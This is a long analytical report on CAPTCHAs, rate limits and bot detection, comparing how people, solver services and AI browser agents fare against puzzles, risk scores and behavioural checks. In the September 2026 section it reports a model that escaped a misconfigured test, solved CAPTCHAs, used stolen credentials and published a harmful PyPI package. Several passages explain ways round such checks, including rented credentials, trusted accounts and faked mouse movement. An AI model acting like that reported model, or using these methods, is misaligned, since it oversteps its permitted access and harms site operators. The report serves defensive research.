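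On a site meant for human readers, puzzles designed for AI agents can also hinder legitimate users more than the agents. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) presents word puzzles that force a language model to generate a lot of text. Solving them cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them, so a website could afford to issue them in bulk. People who tried them on a test site took 11 minutes and solved only some, while a browser agent, an AI system that operates a web browser, solved them all in two to five minutes.

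If everybody uses similar agents, each visit takes about the same resources for all of them, and the gate mainly burdens whoever visits most. That burden may be enough to keep a server running. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes an older defence in which a server requires a client to solve a puzzle before it sets aside any capacity for the connection. An attacker trying to overwhelm the server has to solve a great many puzzles, while an ordinary visitor solves one.

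### One party with many accounts

A rate limit also targets volume, but it doesn't affect an account until the account reaches its cap. It works only if the adversary can't easily get more accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved how difficult it is to prevent one person from getting many accounts when no trusted authority verifies identities.

"The Sybil Attack" (Douceur, 2002) considers a computer that knows other parties only by the messages they send. To check that two identities belong to different parties, the computer has to set tasks that one party couldn't do alone. If an adversary has a thousand times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant, the adversary can do a thousand of these tasks at once and pose as a thousand participants. A website that wants to admit people with old phones has to set a task that an old phone can manage, so one powerful server could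 pass for many of them.

This assumes that the computer tests everybody at the same moment. Websites normally can't, because people sign up at different times. An adversary can then register any number of accounts by using the same machine for one task after another. A storage test is a partial exception because the computer can keep checking the stored data, but participants would then have to fill most of their disks with it. Asking members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much either. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, an adversary who controls three accounts can approve any number of others.

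A limit per account is therefore a limit per person only if somebody trustworthy makes sure that each person has only one account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with showing that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks, but notes that he offers no way to establish that a person hasn't registered before. In practice, this takes an expensive manual or in-person check, and the issuer also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Personhood credentials are digital proofs meant to show that their holder is a real and distinct person without revealing the holder's name.

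### What a rate limit costs an adversary

An operator without such an issuer can still make accounts cost something. An adversary who wants V exchanges with an AI model in D days, through accounts that each allow L exchanges a day, needs V/(L × D) accounts. Suppose the adversary wants a million answers in 30 days, perhaps to train a rival model. If each account allows 500 exchanges a day, it supplies 15,000 answers in that time, so the adversary needs 67 accounts. At $5 each, they cost $335.

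| Project | Limit of 500 a day | Limit of 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 exchanges in 30 days | 67 accounts, $335 | 667 accounts, $3,335 |
| 1,000,000 exchanges in 300 days | 7 accounts, $35 | 67 accounts, $335 |
| 40 exchanges in 30 days | 1 account, $5 | 1 account, $5 |

Cutting the limit to a tenth makes the large project ten times as expensive, which might deter a student but probably not a company that expects to save millions. It also cuts off heavy legitimate users. An engineer who needs 200 exchanges a day never reaches the higher limit, but under the lower one has to stop a quarter of the way through the day's work or open four accounts, which the operator may well mistake for part of an adversary's network.

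The operator could keep the limit at 500 and charge $50 for an account, which would bring the adversary's bill to $3,350. That would spare the engineer but drive away people who want to ask a few questions a month. Closing the adversary's accounts after three days would be better. Each account would then supply only 1,500 exchanges, so the adversary would again need 667 accounts, and nobody else would pay more. But the operator would first have to recognise the accounts, and adversaries run account networks so that no single account looks unusual.

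The project that needs 40 exchanges fits into one account on one day, so neither limit affects it. Even a limit of one exchange a day would only make this adversary buy a second account for another $5, and would make the service useless to almost everyone else.

### Renting someone else's credential

A strict issuer can stop one person from registering twice, but it can't easily stop people from lending out what they receive. A transferable credential is a proof of identity or trust that its holder can lend, rent or sell. An adversary who can't qualify for one can pay somebody who has. The credential then deters misuse only while

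rent > value of the misuse to the adversary

The rent for a verified account depends on what its holder stands to lose. Suppose the account is worth $2,000 to the holder, and there is a one in ten chance that the holder will lose it because the operator notices the misuse. The expected loss is $200, so a careful holder would charge at least that much. That rent deters a swindler who hopes to make $50, but not an intruder who expects to make $10,000. An operator can raise the rent by detecting misuse more often or by making the account more valuable to keep.

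An adversary can rent from whichever verified holder charges least, though, just as they can buy the best CAPTCHA solver on sale. With 100,000 holders, they need to find only one who is short of money, doesn't understand the risk or plans to give up the account anyway. To deter the adversary, that holder's rent must exceed the value of everything the adversary can do before the operator revokes the credential. A rent that is too high for a single fraud may still be worth paying if the adversary can commit a hundred.

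A limit of one account per person still makes high volume expensive. If renting each account costs $200, the project that needed 67 accounts would cost $13,400 instead of $335, and the adversary would have to deal with 67 people, any of whom might tell someone. The project with 40 exchanges would need only one account, for $200.

### Poor and impatient adversaries

The best argument for making access slower or more expensive is that most adversaries won't spend much time or money on it. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* explains that Anubis stops the most common crawlers because they can't run the puzzle's code. The few that can solve it get through because they are "functionally a browser". Xe Iaso, who wrote Anubis, told Open Source Security (2026) that it is "mostly doing rate limiting". Someone copying millions of sites has little reason to write special code for one of them, so even a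 puzzle with poorly set difficulty can reduce crawler traffic to a small website for a while.

How long the relief lasts depends on how many sites adopt the same puzzle. Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN expects crawler operators to add code for solving such puzzles once they get in the way. He adds that the operators don't run the crawlers on their own computers, so they have little reason to care about the extra work. This is the same problem Laurie and Clayton raised about stolen machines. Someone has to write the code only once, and after that operators need no more patience than before.

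Impatience matters for rate limits too, because the adversary in the table who can wait 300 days pays a tenth as much as the one who needs the answers within 30 days. Answers from an AI model may lose much of their value if a better model comes out during the wait, so in this case delay alone may be a useful defence.

Counting the adversaries who give up can overstate how much damage a gate prevents. Suppose that out of 1,000 adversaries, 900 would each do $10 of damage, 90 would each do $500 and 10 would each do $100,000, and that each would pay up to the damage they expect to do. A gate that costs $20 to pass stops 90% of them but prevents less than 1% of the damage. Spam and crawling do damage through millions of small acts, so making each act slightly more expensive prevents a good part of it. But nearly all the damage from intrusions into hospital networks comes from people who would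 gladly pay $20 and may need only a few dozen exchanges with a model to prepare an intrusion.

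## Experiments comparing people and machines on CAPTCHA puzzles

Neither of the two most useful recent CAPTCHA studies gave people and programs the same puzzles, which would be the simplest way to find out whether people still do better. The best-known study of people took its machine results from older papers, and the newest study of machines tested no people.

### How often people succeed

In 2010, Elie Bursztein and colleagues ran the first large study of people solving CAPTCHAs. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and from a solver service answered 318,000 CAPTCHAs. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues summarise the results in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023). Distorted text took people 9.8 seconds on average, and they agreed on the answer 71% of the time. Some designs were easier, such as eBay's text puzzles, where agreement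 was 93%.

Websites had switched to other puzzles by the time Searles and colleagues ran their study. They inspected 200 of the most popular sites and found Google's reCAPTCHA on 68 of them. Sliding puzzles and distorted text each appeared on 14. They then paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to solve ten CAPTCHAs each, and recruited another 400 people for a follow-up on who gives up. In total, participants solved 14,000 puzzles.

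The researchers showed each distorted-text puzzle to three people, and at least two gave the same answer 50 to 84% of the time, depending on the design. This can differ from the share of puzzles people passed, because two people can agree on the same mistake, and a correct answer isn't counted if the other two people misread the word. The researchers also counted "k" and "K" as different answers in this range. Ignoring case raises agreement to 93% for simple text, 90% for moving text and 73% for text with lines or shapes over the letters. Earlier studies found between 71% and 96%, so the figures that ignore case are probably the better guide.

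The researchers had pass rates for image puzzles. People passed 81% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, and Google's "most secure" setting made no difference. On hCaptcha, a rival service, they passed 81% on the easy setting and 71% on the difficult one. Even paid participants failed about one in five puzzles. A real website would normally offer another puzzle after a failure, so most of these failures would delay visitors rather than prevent them from getting an account.

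### Where the machine figures came from

Searles and colleagues compare their human results with figures for programs and conclude that programs can be both faster and more accurate. They took every program figure from earlier papers and didn't run any programs themselves.

| Puzzle | People | Programs | Date of the program's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds, 50–84% | under 1 second, 99.8% | 2013 |
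| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3–5 seconds, 71–85% | 1.4 seconds, 100% | 2016 |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 seconds, rate unknown | 5.3 seconds, 96% | 2019 |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 seconds, 81% | 17.5 seconds, 85% | 2020 |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 seconds, 71–81% | 14.9 seconds, 98% | 2021 |

The table's comparison is much weaker than it looks. The 99.8% in the first row is Google's result with its own software, which helped persuade the company to give up distorted text. The time of under a second comes from a different paper, so the table doesn't show that any one program was both that fast and that accurate. The programs also faced different puzzles from the people. CAPTCHA services change their puzzles, so a program that passed 98% of hCaptcha's images in 2021 might have done worse on the ones the participants saw, though it might also have improved by then.

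The table gives human accuracy on the checkbox as 85% on the easy setting and 71% on the hard setting, but these are also the percentages of participants whom Google let through without an image puzzle. The figures seem to measure how far Google trusted the visitors, since people are unlikely to fail to tick a box 29% of the time.

Even if the size of the machines' lead is unreliable, the table shows that for each of these puzzles someone had written a program that passed about as often as people or more often. This makes the puzzles doubtful as a way to keep programs out. The closest pass rates were on reCAPTCHA's images, 81% for people and 85% for a program. At those rates, if every visitor gets three independent tries, 99.3% of people and 99.7% of programs will get through.

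### People who give up or can't see the puzzle

A website also loses legitimate users who leave rather than solve a puzzle. Of the 574 people who started the follow-up study, 174 left before the end. Those who thought they were testing account forms were more than twice as likely to leave as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. The study does not show that the puzzles caused all of these departures, because no group filled in the forms without them, and ten forms in a row are tedious anyway. Doubling the pay halved the number who left in the account-form setting but raised it by half among those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. This difference is hard to explain and suggests that groups of 100 were too small.

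The main study gives better evidence that the setting matters. People took 27% longer on average to solve puzzles that came up while they were creating an account. Older people were also slower, by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would need around 4.5 seconds more than a 20-year-old. This difference is small, but the study may understate it, because only 58 of the 1,400 participants were 60 or older and people who struggle with computers rarely look for work on Mechanical Turk.

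In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) followed more than 3,600 users of reCAPTCHA v2 for 13 months and found that they got better at the checkbox with more attempts. The users found the image puzzles annoying. The researchers concluded that websites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2 and similar tests.

None of these numbers covers blind visitors. Many CAPTCHAs offer a recording of spoken characters instead of a picture, but Searles and colleagues didn't come across any in their inspection of websites and left them out. Their summary of older work suggests that recordings are a poor substitute:

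- In the 2010 study, people took 28.4 seconds over a recording and agreed on the answer 31% of the time.
- In a 2009 study by Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender, participants got 80% of distorted text right but only 39 to 43% of recordings.
- Feng and colleagues, a decade later, measured a median of 47 seconds for recordings and 12 for text.

At a success rate of 40%, more than one person in five would fail all three tries after listening to noisy recordings for a minute or two. Clearer recordings would help people, but they would probably also help speech-recognition software, which researchers have already used to break several audio CAPTCHAs. An adversary can usually request the audio version too, so a website that offers both versions is only as secure as the one that is easier to break.

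### General-purpose models on new puzzles

Researchers had built the programs in the table for particular kinds of puzzle. A browser agent based on a general-purpose AI model can in principle attempt a puzzle it has never seen. To test such agents, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) made the 225 puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld*. The 20 types of puzzle included clicking icons in a given order, sliding a piece into a gap and counting objects. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25% each.

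The 53.3-point gap is too large to be an accident, although the agents' scores are rough. Each agent tried each of the 20 puzzle types once, so a single puzzle changes its score by five points. The choice of puzzles also favoured people, because Luo and colleagues looked for tasks that people find easy and models find hard. They left out distorted text and simple image recognition because ordinary software can solve them. The gap therefore shows that in May 2025 a designer could still find puzzles that were much easier for people than for models, but it doesn't describe CAPTCHAs in general.

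About a year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", reported a larger test of eight models on ten families of puzzles. On pages containing only the puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. The weakest three models averaged about 20% or less. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6's 90% and o3's 40% doesn't reliably measure a year's progress, because the puzzles were different and HLL includes distorted text.

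Accuracy also varied widely between types of puzzle, which the overall average doesn't show. Four of the eight models read every piece of distorted text correctly, and a fifth read 97.75%. When the task was to click a set of icons in order, the models averaged only 21.0%, and even Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 55.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 96.5% of tile puzzles, where the visitor swaps pieces back into place to restore a picture, although the average across models was only 25.3%. Overlap therefore depends on both the task and the model, and a website can't learn much from either average.

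Models often recognise the right object and then click slightly beside it. They also lose track of which icons they have already clicked, or submit too early. These errors are probably easier to fix than a failure to understand the picture.

### Clutter, harder puzzles and action traces

Song and colleagues then tested three variations. The first placed the puzzle on a realistic page with other content and decoy buttons. The second made five of the families harder, for example by requiring a more exact slider position or by mixing up two pairs of tiles instead of one. The third, covering eight families, counted a correct answer only if the record of clicks and drags also looked right. The numbers in brackets are each model's clean-page scores on the same families.

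| Model | Clean pages | Cluttered pages | Harder puzzles | Valid action trace required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% (97.8%) | 23.8% (88.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% (73.7%) | 45.0% (71.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% (79.2%) | 26.3% (65.8%) |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% (47.0%) | 11.3% (51.0%) |

Clutter had the smallest effect, and GPT-5.4 did no worse overall with it. Its score on sliders rose from 68.5% to 100% on cluttered pages, while its score on a board puzzle fell from 61.5% to 26%. Clutter is unlikely to make a slider easier, so some of the differences between conditions may arise because the researchers ran the tests in separate batches.

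Harder puzzles stopped the models much more often, but HLL has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many people they would stop. A website should switch to the hard versions at once if people still solve 95% of them, but if people solve only 60%, the hard versions would distinguish people from Claude Opus 4.6 no better than chance. There is some reason to worry, since hCaptcha's difficult setting cut people's success rate from 81% to 71%.

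HLL also allowed models up to 1,200 seconds on each puzzle, whereas people in the 2023 study averaged under 45 seconds on every type of puzzle. A website with a two-minute limit might have rejected many of the attempts that HLL counts as successes.

The models tested in HLL are no longer the newest; Anthropic, for example, has since released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. HLL's scores are therefore best read as a record of what models could do in the first half of 2026.

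### When the answer is the same but the process isn't

The results with action traces support the best argument that tests can still work, which is that movement might distinguish people from programs even when their answers don't. For example, a person and a program might both drag a slider to the right place but move it differently.

HLL's rules require the pointer to move without sudden jumps on slider puzzles. On icon puzzles, they reject clicks that all land at nearly the same distance and direction from the centre of their targets, as a program's clicks tend to do. Other rules reject a visitor who repeats the same wrong selection several times or makes a move the puzzle doesn't allow. Under these rules, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 98.25% to 10% on sliders and from 96.5% to 0% on tile puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored well below Claude when only answers counted, scored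 higher than Claude under the rules.

According to AI Productivity's *CAPTCHAs Still Catch AI Agents, New Research Finds*, Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, found that CAPTCHA systems could still tell agents from people, mainly by how the agents behaved over a whole browsing session. Roundtable has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but HLL suggests the same for single puzzles.

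Models also seem to break the task up differently from people. Luo and colleagues asked people and o3 to count the steps each puzzle requires. For a puzzle about clicking four icons in order, a person's count was three and o3's was five, including memorising the order and checking the page after each click. Counting steps on request isn't the same as solving the puzzle, but agents do work in a cycle of looking at a screenshot, choosing an action and looking again. This makes them slow, which a website can easily measure.

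How long such differences last depends on where they come from. Pointer jumps and perfectly regular clicks come mostly from the software that turns a model's decisions into mouse events. A programmer who knows the check's rules could add small movements and random offsets without changing the model, so a check that relies on these signs might last only weeks once someone wants to beat it. Repeated mistakes and illegal moves come from the model itself and should become rarer as models improve. Behaviour over a whole session is harder to fake, especially if the operator keeps the check secret and changes it, but an adversary can record real people and replay what they did. No experiment so far has measured how long any of these checks works against someone trying to get past it.

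Ordinary agents may remain recognizable as agents for longer than that, because their developers want them to finish tasks and have little reason to make them move a mouse like a person. Companies have likewise had little reason to make AI text resemble a random person's writing. Process checks would then remain useful against careless automation, but they would stop a legitimate user's agent more reliably than an adversary's disguised one.

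The checks can also reject real people. Someone who uses a keyboard or a switch instead of a mouse may produce no drag, and HLL didn't test whether real visitors pass its rules. A strict time limit would be hardest for people who listen to recordings to meet.

### The reports of September 2026

In September 2026, two stories about the newest models seemed to contradict each other. The first came from Anthropic's assessment of security tests that had gone wrong. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a fictional company, but a configuration error gave it access to the real internet. The model set out to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public collection that most Python software comes from. To do that, it needed an email address and an account, and it had to get past CAPTCHAs to obtain them.

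Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, describes the published transcript. In one puzzle, the model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly without settling on an answer, until the challenge expired and it had to start again. At another point it kept solving CAPTCHAs for half an hour to get an email address it already had. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who read the transcript, estimated that CAPTCHA attempts made up about 95% of it.

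This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic's timeline assigns about 560 of the run's 1,881 actions to other things, such as looking for a phone number and using stolen credentials. Even a much smaller share would be remarkable, given that Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, gives the length as 1,022 pages. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, mentions hundreds of pages. It also reports that the model had no trouble with a distorted-text puzzle. Even after the model had learned to solve the images, it kept losing sessions because its reasoning took more than two minutes and the website's token expired.

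In the end, Claude Mythos 5 registered the account and published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies scanning new packages. The CAPTCHAs took the model a lot of time, which would matter a great deal to a spammer who needs ten thousand accounts but much less to an intruder who needs only one.

Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, discusses the Claude transcript alongside unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", Neal Agarwal's game parodying CAPTCHAs. (The post links to a different Anthropic document, but the transcript was released with the assessment of the security tests.) Schneier concludes, "It's hard to know what to believe right now."

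The report about GPT-6 Astra, if true, conflicts less with the other report than it appears to, because the two concern different models and puzzles, and both models eventually succeeded. The game may also have been more forgiving than a real website. Readers who commented on the post described finding answers by trial and error or looking up help, and one was stuck on the fourth level. A model that can retry a level or find a guide online doesn't have to solve each puzzle on the first try. Each report describes a single run, so neither gives a success rate, and it isn't known how many attempts GPT-6 Astra needed or whether anyone helped it.

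### What an adversary would use

The eight models in HLL had an average pass rate of 47% on clean pages, but an adversary can choose a better model than the average. Using only Claude Opus 4.6 would give 90%, and using the best model for each task family would give 92.5%. On the icon-ordering task, where the best model passed 55.5% of the time, three independent tries would raise the chance of passing at least once to 91%. Even when HLL required a valid action trace, using the best model for each family would have given 49%, compared with 15% for the average model.

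Adversaries can also use programs built for a specific puzzle instead of general-purpose models. The program that passed 98% of hCaptcha's images in 2021 was far less capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, but its makers had built it for that one task. A benchmark of public models can't show whether a similar program exists for today's puzzles, since a business that had one would probably keep it private. Other adversaries will pay people to solve the puzzles.

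A success in these experiments is therefore stronger evidence about a puzzle than a failure. If one cheap solver passes a puzzle reliably, the puzzle no longer keeps out anyone who can get that solver. A failure by eight models applies only to those eight, with the software and instructions the researchers gave them. The average model's performance still matters to people who use AI assistants for ordinary tasks. Someone who asks an assistant to book a train ticket will generally use whichever model came with it, and a puzzle may turn them away even though a determined adversary has already found a way to pass it.

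## Live tests of web bot defences against solver services and AI agents

A program that solves every puzzle in a benchmark, which scores only answers, can still fail to log in to a real website. Deployed defences also check the visitor's browser, the account signed in to it and the history of both, and they often show no puzzle. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested solver services and browser agents on live web pages, where the defence's vendor judged each visit.

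### How a risk score leads to a decision

The risk score in reCAPTCHA v3 runs from 0 (probably a program) to 1 (probably a person), and the default threshold is 0.5. The visitor's browser receives a token from Google and submits it with the form. The website then sends the token back to Google to get the score.

Cloudflare's Turnstile also works in the background and shows at most a checkbox. One version of reCAPTCHA v2 is invisible too, but it shows an image puzzle if the background checks are inconclusive. Ousat and colleagues looked for these services and hCaptcha on the home pages of about 350,000 popular sites. They found at least one on 35,786 sites, two-thirds of which used reCAPTCHA v3. The real number is probably higher, because bot defences are usually on login and sign-up pages.

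Some websites' bot checks are very simple. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with automated browsers. When they ran Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, without a visible window, 15.2% of sites blocked it, compared with 7.2% when they ran it with one. On three-quarters of the sites that blocked only the windowless version, the block depended on how the browser identified itself. Such a check catches careless automation, but anyone who knows about it can get around it.

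### What the solver services could pass

Ousat and colleagues built seven login pages: two with hCaptcha (one on an easy setting, one on a hard setting), two with reCAPTCHA v2, one with reCAPTCHA v3 and two with Turnstile. The pages had been public for over eight months and had received harmless visits every week, so the risk systems weren't assessing a new site.

In each trial, a program sent the details of a page to a solver service, which returned a token. The researchers then submitted the token to the defence's vendor to check whether it worked, rather than relying on the service's claim. They ran 100 trials for each defence that a service offered to solve.

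| Defence | Services offering it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, both versions | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Turnstile, both versions | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, average 23% |

A correct answer to a puzzle passes no matter who produced it, so an adversary can buy one. reCAPTCHA v3 instead scores the session that the token came from, and a session on a solver's own servers probably has little of the history of a real person's browser. Turnstile doesn't fit this explanation well. Six services passed it every time even though it also shows no puzzle, so removing the puzzle doesn't stop solver services by itself.

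The 23% average success rate makes reCAPTCHA v3 look stronger than it is, because it includes three services that never reached the threshold, and customers can avoid those. The best service succeeded 63% of the time and took about 40 seconds per attempt. If attempts are independent, a customer who tries three times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A website could penalise failed attempts, but the trials didn't include this.

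### Agents with their usual browsers

The researchers next asked six ready-made browser agents to log in to each page and solve any puzzles they met, giving each agent 20 attempts per page. Manus, a commercial agent, failed every time. The cloud versions of two others, Browser Use and Skyvern, got through reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha using built-in CAPTCHA solvers. None of the agents solved certain harder hCaptcha puzzles, including one that requires dragging pieces of pipe into place.

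Only NanoBrowser passed reCAPTCHA v3 consistently. It is an extension that runs inside the user's own Chrome browser, which in this test was signed in to a consumer Google account. This result suggested that the browser mattered more than the agent.

Twenty attempts are enough to show large differences, but an agent that fails all 20 could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, which is enough for an adversary who can keep trying.

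### The same agent in four browsers

To find out what the defences' decisions depended on, Ousat and colleagues took four agents they could install themselves and ran each in four browser set-ups. The first was the automated browser that came with the agent. The other three used ordinary Chrome with no account, with a new Google account, and with an established account that had a long history of normal use. The agent and the task stayed the same, so any change in the decision between set-ups must have been due to the browser or account. The table gives the number of agents, out of four, that each defence admitted.

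| Defence | Agent's own browser | Chrome, no account | Chrome, new account | Chrome, established account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Turnstile, invisible | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each agent had 20 attempts in each set-up. With reCAPTCHA v3, every set-up without the established account scored 0.1. With the account, successful attempts scored between 0.7 and 1.0, and the few failures happened because the agent didn't finish logging in. Ousat and colleagues' results show that invisible reCAPTCHA v2 still refused two agents that had the established account, although they write at one point that it admitted all of them.

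The account determined the result for reCAPTCHA v3 and was necessary but not always sufficient to pass invisible reCAPTCHA v2. It had no effect on Turnstile, whose result depended on whether the browser was genuine and on how the agent produced its clicks and keystrokes.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, support the finding about Google's products, writing that a Google account's reputation and browsing history largely determine whether reCAPTCHA shows a puzzle. They ran their own experiments in fresh browsers without an account so that a good reputation wouldn't let their program skip the puzzles.

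The established account came with years of cookies and browsing history in the same browser. The researchers didn't test these separately, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The researchers also tested only desktop Chrome, so other browsers and phones may give different results.

A more capable model made no difference at the gate, where a weak model with a trusted account does better than a strong model without one. Ousat and colleagues ran two of the agents with four language models each, always with the established account, and made 100 attempts with each combination. Between 55% and 99% of attempts ended in a completed login, depending on the combination. Every completed login scored at least 0.9, including those by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

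### Can adversaries get whatever ordinary people have?

Ousat and colleagues argue that the problem affects any bot defence designed not to bother people. To admit ordinary visitors without a puzzle, the defence has to rely on signals that those visitors already carry. Making these signals accessible, the researchers write, "inherently guarantees that adversaries can acquire, reproduce, and transfer" them, so an adversary can use the same signal repeatedly.

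This seems right for an adversary who needs one account, but it is less clear for one who needs thousands. The researchers already had an established account, so the experiment doesn't show how much time or money it would take to get one. It must take at least some time, because a newly created account didn't work. An adversary who needs thousands would have to repeat this for each one, unless a single account could do all the work.

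How often an adversary can reuse an account therefore matters a great deal. Ousat and colleagues used theirs for hundreds of logins, and they conclude that reCAPTCHA v3 adds no measurable cost per attempt. But they were logging in to their own test page, where there was no reason to block them. The operator of a real website would probably notice hundreds of logins from one browser, but wouldn't know which Google account a visitor has. Only Google can lower the score of an account that appears too often across many sites.

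Google seems to penalise some kinds of reuse. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), a program that kept solving CAPTCHAs from the same network address began to have difficulty after the 19th run. This penalty affects only someone who keeps the same address. No test has measured how long an established account keeps its good score when an adversary uses it heavily on real websites.

Ousat and colleagues suggest tying trust to something that is hard to move, such as a particular phone. This would stop an adversary from copying one trusted browser to many machines, but someone could still rent out the phone.

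### Behaviour as a signal

An adversary using someone else's account may still type differently from its owner. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) asked seven browser agents and 56 students to book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Some agents pasted whole passages at once, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. The agents also scrolled in jumps. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the students, and from each other, almost without error. Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's bot detection on the same seven agents, and it detected one.

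Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found a similar gap without looking at behaviour. They sent six agents to nine test sites, whose defences included reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile and Anubis. Some agents got past all the defences, but the researchers could still tell all six from people by combining details of the network connection and the browser. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot.

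These results count against the idea that a trusted account makes an agent indistinguishable from its owner. Deployed defences seem to be missing evidence they could collect. But detection was easier in both studies than it would be on a public website. Fayolle and colleagues took their examples of human visits from their own computers, which can't represent the variety of real visitors. The classifier in *FP-Agent* was trained and tested on the same seven agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), classifiers that sorted visitors only into humans and bots misclassified 30 to 39% of AI agents as human.

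The agents in *FP-Agent* also had no particular reason to imitate people. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has such a reason. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, which sells behavioural detection.

About 100 people and three general-purpose models first attempted 30 short tasks. On 13 of the tasks, the models did about as well as people. A classifier given only the results of those 13 tasks had an average AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing, while one given data on how each participant went about the task reached 0.88. On two CAPTCHA tasks, people and models had nearly the same success rates but clicked the tiles in different patterns.

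The researchers then tried to make models behave more like people on three text-based decision-making tasks. Averaged over the measured features, the general-purpose models differed from people by 1.07 to 1.65 standard deviations. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human decisions, differed by 0.44, and the classifier labelled it human in 44% of runs. Models trained directly on the measured features came within 0.22, but the difference rose to 0.66 on a task they hadn't been trained on.

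An adversary who knows what the gate measures can therefore also acquire the behaviour needed to pass it. The experiment didn't cover mouse movement or typing, which an adversary may be able to replay from recordings.

### What the vendors report

Companies that sell bot detection also publish their own tests, and their products tend to win. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five systems. Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human, came first, detecting over 86% of automated visits, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha. FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile came last, and the lowest detection rate was 33%. Roundtable's founders, Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal, are also among the Proof of Human researchers in the study above.

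Each system faced 150 visits, divided equally between simple scripts, tools that take over a person's real browser, and AI agents. The average over all three is a poor measure of how well a system detects agents. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* says that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect AI agents in real browsers. This agrees with Ousat and colleagues if those browsers had a trusted history. reCAPTCHA v3 could still have a good overall result, since it may catch most of the scripts.

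The hCaptcha figure needs even more caution because it partly measures whether agents attempted the puzzles. Roundtable counted a visit as detected whenever hCaptcha showed a puzzle, unless the agent solved it. Roundtable's instructions didn't encourage agents to try the puzzles, and many refused. Most could solve them easily when they did try, and an adversary would choose an agent that doesn't refuse.

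*Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a newer test, announced in October 2026 by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The company said that its new product caught at least 98.8% of agents built to hide their automation, and that none of six widely used tools caught more than 14.8%. These results are much worse for rival tools than Roundtable's, but disguised agents are harder to catch than simple scripts, which may explain much of the difference. Rijo points out that Resemble AI didn't publish the number of visits, a list of the agents or how often its product mistakes people for machines.

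DataDome, another vendor, tested websites instead of products. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten of DataDome's automated visitors. DataDome has a commercial interest in this finding because those sites are potential customers. Some of them may have no reason to keep programs out of their public pages.

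### The case for keeping puzzles

hCaptcha (2026) defended its puzzles in a February blog post. It reported that attack traffic regularly falls by 70 to 90% after a site installs hCaptcha Enterprise. The company says it quickly drops or changes any puzzle that programs start to solve more often, and that models still see differently enough from people to make new puzzles possible for years.

The drop in traffic is weaker evidence than it seems, because operators often buy protection during an attack and some attacks would have faded anyway. The post doesn't give the number of sites or compare them with similar ones that made no change. Adversaries may also have moved to easier targets, which helps the customers but doesn't reduce abuse overall.

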